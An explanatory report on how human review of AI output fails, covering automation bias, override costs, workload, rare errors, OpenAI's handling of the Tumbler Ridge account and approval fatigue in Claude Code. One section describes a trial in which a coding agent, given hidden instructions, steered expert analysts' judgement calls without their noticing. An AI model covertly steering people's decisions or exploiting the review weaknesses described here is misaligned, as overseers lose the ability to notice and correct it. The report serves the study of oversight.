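| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost 37 percentage points. They could see the whole image, so a lack of evidence does not explain the drop. The experimenters made up the 40 suggestions, and nearly a third were wrong, so the figures do not predict error rates with a real product in a clinic.

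An obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case when they might otherwise just accept a suggestion. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it on 48 doctors and final-year medical students in Germany (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

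Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. A randomly chosen half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

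Accuracy across the two groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the judge-first group had been before seeing the AI's recommendation. The bad advice was therefore leading people to make mistakes they could have avoided by themselves.

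The last block measures the catch rate directly. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so participants were correct exactly when they rejected it. Those who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65% of its wrong answers, while those who judged first rejected 52%, which is about chance. With only 24 people in each group, the gap is less than two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

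Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. More than a third of the participants were students, but adjusting for experience did not change the results. The setting was also artificial, since participants could not examine a patient and the AI's decline was unusually steep.

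### Why a first answer may not survive

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still miss its errors, even when their first judgement is good. If h is the chance that a reviewer's own answer is right when the AI's is wrong, and k is the chance that they keep that answer after seeing the AI's, the catch rate on a yes-or-no question is roughly h × k. A clerk who would spot 80% of errors alone, but abandons a third of those correct answers after seeing the AI disagree, catches 53%. Judging first can protect the reviewer's initial answer from the AI's influence, but it does little to stop them from abandoning that answer later.

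The heart-sound trial fits this account. In the judge-first group, first answers did not become measurably less accurate over the four blocks, but people's confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own judgement when they should have questioned the system.

If they believed that figure, giving way was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

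(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

so the doctor should usually defer. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives 0.2, and the doctor should usually hold firm. Nobody had told the participants about the drop, and they received no feedback from which to work it out. A hospital could improve their chances by showing recent measured accuracy in place of a validation figure that may be out of date.

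Earlier studies had given Schlicker and colleagues reason to expect a better result. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues reported the same of partial explanations in 2025. The results may differ because people who rely less on an AI also reject more of its good advice, but that can't explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, where every rejection was correct.

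A likelier reason is that people in the heart-sound trial could do little once they disagreed with the AI. They saw a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", and could replay a recording they had already heard. They had no new evidence and no reasoning to test, so they had to decide whom to trust. A partial explanation leaves the person some of the reasoning to do, which may give them a better basis for keeping their answer. This mechanism is a guess, and no experiment here compares the designs directly. On the present evidence, an office that introduces judging first should measure whether its reviewers keep their correct answers rather than assume they will.

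### When both answers are defensible

The tasks in all of these experiments had right answers. Much expert work involves choices on which two competent people could disagree, and a reviewer can defer to an AI on these without missing any error. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial of such choices, in October 2026. For the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people with experience of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

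The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to expand or end the service, and had set a threshold of a 3–4% productivity gain. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes the four choices analysts had to make to reach a recommendation.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
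|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method | Compare changes before and after enrolment | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Whose benefit to estimate | Farms that enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger farms count for more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it past the board's threshold. For each analyst, a coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour and which option it would favour on each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about any of this.

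The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Reversing the coin would therefore have changed the outcome of about 72% of choices (86% minus 14%). Some analysts had already taken a side when the agent argued for the other one. They switched in 60% of such cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German site about AI. Herdagdelen and colleagues put that rate 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed with them.

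More often, the analyst had no prior view to overturn. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An hour was ample time to ask about alternatives, so time alone did not produce independent judgement.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this result holds up, a manager who reserves only the final decision for human judgement is acting too late.

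The trial has limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and all the results come from one task with synthetic data. The analysts were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The agent was also told to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. In a separate check, though, an agent without such instructions still picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

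### Why this kind of deference is hard to detect

Reviewers in Anthropic's trial who chose yield per hectare were not making an error, so a catch rate has no meaning here and a seeded test would not reveal the problem. It is fair to ask whether there is a problem. If both options are sound, accepting the agent's preference saves time, and an analyst who finds its argument persuasive may be right to agree.

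That is a good defence for a single analysis, but a weaker one when many people use the same model. Suppose the benefits office's rules allow either a strict or a generous reading of "urgent need", and clerks on their own would split evenly. If the AI always argues for the strict reading and clerks follow it 86% of the time, the office has moved most of the way to a strict policy without anyone deciding to. Each file would still pass a check for mistakes. An organisation that wanted several independent opinions would also get much the same opinion from each person.

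The AI may still have improved the work in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the trial, gives the share of analyses with serious flaws in method or code as 55% without AI and 6% with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison was not randomised. Eleven of the 61 analysts had chosen not to use AI, and they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or habits. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but we can't tell how much of it was due to the agent.

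An agent can reduce coding mistakes and also settle the judgement calls. A deployer who wants fewer mistakes but does not want the agent to settle those calls has to identify them in advance and treat them differently from the rest of the work.

### What written reasons can prove

Anthropic's trial casts doubt on how well written reasons show that a person really considered a case, although requiring them is the usual way to show it. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

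The analysts may not have been hiding anything. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people explaining a choice normally give their reasons, not who first suggested them. But a manager reading those justifications would have had little chance of telling which analysts had reached their own view. Reasons written after seeing the AI's answer can show that a reviewer understood an argument, but they are weak evidence that the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion without that answer.

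A record made in stages is more useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting decisions that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Having clinicians judge first helps even when it does not improve accuracy, because without their initial answer nobody can see what the AI changed. Schlicker and colleagues add that independent assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though they take longer.

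The reason for a change is also worth recording. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. When they changed a grade, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Looking again at an overlooked shadow deepens the examination, but a trainee who feels surer because the AI agrees may not have re-examined the image.

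Judgement calls have no right answer to score the changes against, so the record has to show which alternatives the person considered. KIberblick suggests that people note their own inclination before prompting the agent, ask it for the best argument on the other side, and write down which options it proposed and which they examined. In the benefits office, a clerk could enter "generous reading, because of the eviction notice" before opening the AI's recommendation. If the final decision then followed the strict reading, a supervisor could ask what the clerk had learned in between.

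## Consequence: what a review can change

A clerk who has noticed an error still has to get it changed. The share of noticed errors that somebody corrects in time, c, depends on how much authority the clerk has and how burdensome it is to use. An override can also affect other files if it leads somebody to repair, pause or withdraw the AI system.

### Block, change or comment

A clerk with full authority can replace the AI's refusal with an award. A clerk who can only block decisions can hold back the refusal letter, but a colleague has to make the new decision. A clerk who can only comment depends on someone else reading the comment and agreeing with it.

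In the selective design of the invented benefits office, clerks notice 9.6 errors a day. If they can change decisions themselves and succeed nine times in ten, they correct 8.6 of them. If they can only attach a note, and a manager acts on half of the notes, the office corrects 4.8, even though the clerks read the files just as carefully. Delay can also prevent corrections. If the manager takes two days to countersign an override and the letters go out every evening, the office corrects no errors before the decisions take effect, even if the manager eventually approves every override.

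In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write that reviewers need authority, as well as time and evidence, for human review to be more than nominal. Their perspective paper does not estimate how often reviewers lack authority. In the best-documented cases, reviewers had the formal power to disagree, but using it had serious drawbacks.

### What ten extra minutes do

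Suppose approving the AI's output takes one click, while overriding it takes ten extra minutes, most of them spent writing a reason. Clerks who check everything have three minutes for each file, so a clerk who makes five overrides in a day falls about 17 files behind a colleague who makes none.

The burden of the form falls entirely on the clerk who disagrees, at the moment of disagreeing. A manager could reasonably think it trivial, because it takes little of the office's time as a whole. Under the selective design, overriding all 9.6 noticed errors would take 96 minutes out of 50 hours of staff time, or about 3%.

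Let p be the clerk's own estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong about a file. Let L be what it would cost the clerk to let an error through, whether in conscience or in trouble at work, and W what a wrong override would cost. The extra effort of overriding is k. If we measure all three in minutes of the clerk's time, overriding is worthwhile for the clerk when

p × L > k + (1 − p) × W

or, rearranged, when p > (k + W) / (L + W). A clerk who would give up 30 minutes to prevent a wrongful refusal, and who faces no penalty for a wrong override, needs to be more than 10/30, or 33%, sure that the AI is wrong. The table adds some penalties.

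| What the clerk faces | L | W | k | How sure the clerk must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute form | 30 | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| Ten-minute form, reprimand for a wrong override | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| Two-minute form, same reprimand | 30 | 20 | 2 | 44% |
| Ten-minute form, same reprimand, and a penalty for missed errors | 60 | 20 | 10 | 38% |

In the second row, a clerk who thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong will still approve its output. If the clerks reach 60% confidence that the AI is wrong on only half of the 9.6 errors they notice each day, the office corrects at most 4.8 a day. Nobody has told the clerks to agree with the AI, and each of them may be acting sensibly.

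The lowest threshold is not necessarily the best, because wrong overrides do harm. In the check-everything example, they outnumbered the corrections. Leaving aside review time, an office that considered a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful approval would want its clerks to override whenever p exceeded 20%, which is lower than every threshold in the table.

Requiring reasons for approvals as well as overrides would remove the imbalance, but at ten minutes for each of 300 files it would roughly double the day's work. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people using high-stakes systems justify decisions in their own words. That is practical for a small number of serious decisions. For the rest, an office could offer a short list of grounds for overriding and ask for free text only when none fits.

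### Poland, the Home Office and naviHealth

In Poland's job centres, changing an unemployed person's profile could matter a great deal to them. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of unemployed people were assigned to the first of the three profiles, 65% to the second and 33% to the third. AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile, where their chances of getting help were lower.

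Clerks still rarely changed a result, because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These figures make it hard to read the clerks' approvals as agreement, but they don't show how many profiles clerks should have changed, since a centre can find a tool useless without thinking most of its results are wrong.

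A Polish clerk who disagreed also had little to cite in support. The law named the three profiles, but the rules for sorting people into them existed only inside the software, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains. The burden of disagreeing probably does not fully explain the clerks' behaviour. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) traces it to four groups of factors: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Some clerks may simply have trusted the score. The government eventually responded to the criticism by scrapping the system, about five years after introducing it.

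The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to suggest which immigration action an official should consider next. It applies fixed rules rather than a trained model. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a suggestion but not why they accept one, and that they have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

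The Home Office disputes that this amounts to automated decision-making. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on one of the requests, sets out the department's reply. The department says it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject any recommendation they think inappropriate. It also says that the tool does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application, and that an acceptance has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system.

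That last step also adds work to accepting, which narrows the imbalance. Whether it catches errors too depends on who does it. A second official might look at the case afresh, but one who has just clicked "accept" is likely to type in the action and move on. The absence of an acceptance target also offers limited reassurance. Privacy International complains of heavy targets and backlogs in casework, and a target for the number of cases finished would discourage officials from spending time on a written explanation, even if nobody counted acceptances.

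The regulator accepted the Home Office's description in a dispute over which documents the department could withhold, and did not test how officials respond to the tool. In August 2025, Privacy International took its objections to the same regulator under data protection law (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). A supporting statement on behalf of affected clients alleges that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Without both a rejection rate and an error rate, outsiders can't tell how much the unequal paperwork changes decisions.

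The reported pressure was more direct at naviHealth, a US company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. The company manages rehabilitation stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, and its nH Predict software estimates how many days of care a patient will need. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

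On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not add a day without missing it. If it applied to the average across a caseload, staff who gave one patient three extra days would have to shorten other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, which it said followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It said the prediction served as a guide for families and care providers. This may accurately describe the formal procedure, but it does not address the reported target. If staff risk their jobs by departing from the prediction, it will shape the length of care whatever its official status.

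### When a machine can overrule the person

Professional tennis provides unusually good data on how people behave when somebody may publicly correct them, although there the machine reviews the human. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, would settle it in front of the crowd. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, by the economists David Almog, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Daniel Martin, studies umpires' calls from before and after the change, using ball-tracking data to identify the wrong ones.

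Tennis umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. They also began to call more balls in, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes were out balls that they called in.

A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more embarrassing than a wrong "in" call. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and if the screen then shows that the ball was in, everyone in the stadium knows the umpire spoiled a point. After a wrong "in" call, play continues. The economists attribute the pattern to umpires' discomfort at being overruled by a machine, which made them pay more attention and also made them more anxious to avoid the conspicuous mistake.

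The tournaments did not introduce Hawk-Eye as a randomised experiment, and a benefits clerk does not work in front of a crowd. But the same mechanism could easily operate in an office. If managers examine every override and never look at approvals, W rises while L stays the same, and clerks can protect themselves by approving. A manager who then saw fewer wrong overrides would not know whether wrong approvals had increased.

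### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish argues that the person nearest to a failure in a highly automated system protects the technology by bearing the moral and legal responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

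One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had taken over most of the flying and then returned it to them just when it was difficult. The pilots made grave mistakes and bear some of the blame. Elish asks how much of it belongs to the people who designed the situation they were in.

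A signature can create the same arrangement in an office. The Home Office told Privacy International that the final decision always rests with the caseworker. That makes the caseworker answerable, but how much control they have depends on the evidence and time available to them and the consequences of rejecting the system's recommendation.

Punishing missed errors more heavily (a higher L) can make clerks more willing to override, as the last row of the earlier table suggests. This can work for errors that a clerk had a fair chance of seeing. But if an AI-written summary leaves out the decisive document, a higher L won't help the clerk find it. The clerk can only reject more outputs on little evidence or keep records that will look good later. Blaming the clerk also gives the deployer an explanation for the failure, so it has less reason to fix the summary. Who is liable under statute is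 a separate matter.

### Corrections that change nothing

If an override changes only one file, the AI can make the same mistake the next day. Suppose a large local employer redesigns its payslips and the AI starts to misread them, causing four of the office's 20 daily errors. Under the selective design the clerks correct 43% of errors, so about 2.3 of these four get through each day, or 45 in a month of 20 working days. If somebody reads the overrides as a group and fixes the fault after the first week, about 34 of the 45 are prevented.

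When a fault can't be repaired quickly, somebody in the office needs the authority to pause the system, and a rule for when to do so. Periodic checks are a weak substitute. The Home Office told Privacy International that it checks IPIC's data and rules once a year, using random samples. A fault that appeared just after a check could last almost twelve months, unless rejections by caseworkers prompted somebody to look sooner.

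Reviewers also need to know what happened to their corrections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week they read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The students had already read the assistant's answers by then, so the feedback could help only later users.

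For the first two months, the feedback did not change what students saw, because the lecturer wanted to establish how good it was first. In a workshop after six weeks, seven of the eight tutors raised the uncertain effect of their work, and one said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". The tutors found the task repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings.

In week nine, the researchers condensed the tutors' feedback into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep explanations of context short and give away less in its hints. They also updated the review screen so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, share interesting ones with each other, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the other gave the same rating. Yet in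 the second workshop, all eight still asked whether their interventions mattered. They had seen one change in three months, and one tutor said that improvements were "not always so visible".

Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot make up for a missing connection between a correction and its effect. The evidence for this is modest, because the study had only eight tutors and no comparison group. Several changes were also introduced together, so it is unclear which of them raised the ratings. The study shows how the tutors came to feel about review that seemed to have no effect, but not whether they reviewed less well, since the researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

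The lecturer's caution was also partly justified. Tutors disagreed about how much help the assistant should give, and one noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite of a problem in another. Feeding such comments straight into the system would have given it conflicting guidance. Somebody first had to decide what good AI tutoring looks like, and Faas and colleagues think this decision belongs to the teaching team or the deployer, not to whichever tutor reviews a conversation. But a lecturer who holds back a change can still tell the tutors that it is on hold and why.

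### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. More than 25 others were injured. Eight months earlier, staff at OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT account and discussed whether to tell the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a referral.

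According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days that June. About a dozen employees discussed the case. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a later Journal investigation, gives two of the reasons: the company judged the material to be fantasy at the time, and it was concerned about the user's privacy.

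That investigation, The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026), found dozens of chats in which the shooter imagined or role-played mass shootings. Judging the reviewers by all of this material would be unfair, because the newspaper analysed more than 28,000 exchanges on two accounts, and some of them took place after the June review.

In this case the automated flag worked, and so did the human reading, at least to the extent that several people recognised a possible danger. The remaining decision was what to do about it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement from two months after the ban, describes a small team with the authority to ban accounts and says the company may refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. According to the Journal, employees could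 argue for a referral, but management made the decision. The employees could therefore ban the account, but could only give their opinion on the step that might have mattered outside ChatGPT.

The ban achieved little. 凤凰网 reports that two days later the user logged in to an existing second account and continued having similar conversations for months. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

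The two possible mistakes would have harmed different people. A needless referral can send police to the home of somebody who was writing fiction, and that person will complain. A banned user can appeal. When a company wrongly decides not to refer, the people in danger don't know that anyone made a decision about them, so the company hears no objection until it is too late. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because that would have depended on what the police did with it.

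OpenAI has since changed its procedure. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for a case to count as a credible and imminent risk, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reassessment of the thresholds for automated flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss a flag, escalate it for deeper investigation or find grounds for a ban, and the company refers imminent and credible threats to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April for not alerting law enforcement.

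The number of referrals has risen steeply. A digest of the Journal's reporting, Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, puts the usual figure at 15 to 30 a year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's figure of over 200 for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how many involved a real danger.

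Much about the original decision is still in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI denies legal responsibility for the shooter's crimes. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). For now, the public account of the company's internal discussion comes from its own statements and from what people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

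O'Leary's letter says OpenAI would refer the account under its new criteria "if it were discovered today". The company had begun revising those criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. The letter does not mention any new review of accounts that reviewers had closed under the old criteria. A company that keeps a list of its closest decisions can reopen them whenever it changes the threshold. This account, which a dozen people had argued over, would then have had a second review with very little extra work.

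## How workload weakens review

Suppose budget cuts leave the invented benefits office with four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files, for a total of 1,440 minutes. They would have about 1.4 minutes per application if they reviewed all 1,000 of the day's applications, and 15 minutes if they reviewed only 96.

Reviewers spend some of those minutes opening the file and logging the result. If that takes one minute per file, then as workload rises, the time left for reading falls by a larger proportion than the total time per file.

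| Files reviewed in a day | Minutes per file | Minutes left for reading |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 15 | 14 |
| 200 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 480 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a wrongful refusal led to an eviction, and the office responds by adding 104 housing cases to the 96 files it already reviews, without adding staff. Reviewers then have less than half as much time to read each of the original 96 files, although nobody decided that those files needed less.

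A heavy workload can lower the catch rate even when every file gets its 15 minutes, because attention may fade over a long session. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and this can happen to a fresh reviewer with no deadline. Lack of time, fading attention and rare errors are separate problems, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Less time per case: US patent examiners

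The best evidence on the effect of review time comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether it deserves a patent. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner has to grant it unless they can give a reason to reject it. Approval is the default, much as it is for a clerk who can accept an AI's output with one click.

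The office sets the expected hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%.

| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts in review time as a natural experiment. They studied about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so fixed differences between lenient and strict examiners don't affect the results. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion should not have brought easier cases. Examiners also reach each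 grade after different numbers of years, which helps to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

Grant rates rose with each promotion. At GS-14, with about half as much time, examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications than they had at GS-7. The rise was 10.3 points when the analysis estimated the effect of experience separately. The office granted 68% of all applications in the data. Examiners also relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because they require combining several earlier documents. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell again, perhaps because examiners learned to work with less time before the next promotion cut it further.

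Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the higher grant rate only meant that junior examiners had been too strict. They looked at US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than those granted by examiners at GS-7. Foreign decisions are an imperfect measure of patent quality, but the result suggests that the extra grants were weaker than average.

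Reduced supervision might also make examiners more lenient, since the last two promotions give them more power to sign off their own work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, and the rejections that declined most were the time-consuming ones. Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at those earlier promotions.

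Wilson-deGrazia and two co-authors raise a more serious objection in a chapter of *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019). Examiners learn to correct flawed applications through an "examiner's amendment", and can then allow them in the first round. They find that this learning explains most of the rise in first-round approvals with seniority, without a loss of quality. A quick approval by a senior examiner may therefore reflect skill. However, first-round approvals are only some of the grants that Frakes and Wasserman counted, and Wilson-deGrazia and her co-authors also find that examination quality differs between junior examiners and those at GS-14.

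Matcham, in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, concludes from an economic model that patent screening is relatively effective overall. Screening can still get worse when examiners have less time. The patent evidence supports the view that time pressure would also weaken review in a benefits office, but it can't be used to estimate by how much, because patent examiners who lose time still have hours for each case.

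### Rare errors are easier to miss

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied how rarity affects detection by having people search images for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

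People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. In 10,000 images, missing 7% of 5,000 targets means 350 misses, while missing 30% of 100 targets means only 30. The effect is therefore not a reason to keep an inaccurate AI. But as an AI improves, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, so a catch rate measured on last year's worse system could overstate the current rate.

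Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one explanation, that people who almost always answer "nothing there" get used to that response and start giving it too fast. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving displays to how readily a searcher responds to a possible target, rather than how soon the searcher gives up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The cause may well differ between tasks.

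People's tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes Wolfe's group tried making to the task, including having people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the group added short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, and this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, distributing monetary rewards unequally improved detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

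The failure of slower responses suggests that giving reviewers more time per file will not be enough on its own. Changing which files they read may do more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applications, or 2%, contain an AI error. If a good risk score puts 12 of those errors into the 96 files that reviewers read, 12.5% of those files contain an error. Selective review can therefore give reviewers more time per file and also make errors less rare among the files they read.

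Fewer than 1% of files in the random sample of those the score did not select contain an error. Because errors are so rare there, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than in the flagged pile. If so, an office that applies the flagged pile's catch rate to the sample would underestimate how many errors its routing rule lets through.

These experiments mostly involve spotting an object or a mark in an image. Reading a benefits file takes longer and requires reasoning, so we can't assume clerks would show the same jump from 7% to 30%. I expect a change in the same direction, particularly where clerks skim for something that looks wrong.

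### When an agent keeps asking for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and every command. A developer could get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

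Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans the agent presented for approval is more telling. Users evidently do push back when they have a whole plan to consider, though it is also easier to object to something in a plan than in a single command.

To measure how often reviewers catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

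Tiredness may explain this decline, but so may the rarity of dangerous requests, and the test can't separate the two. Someone who has answered 50 requests has been working for longer and has also seen 50 ordinary requests, which gives them reason to expect another. A break might relieve the tiredness without changing that expectation. Fading attention can't explain most of the failure, because only about 17% of testers caught the dangerous command even when it came early in a session.

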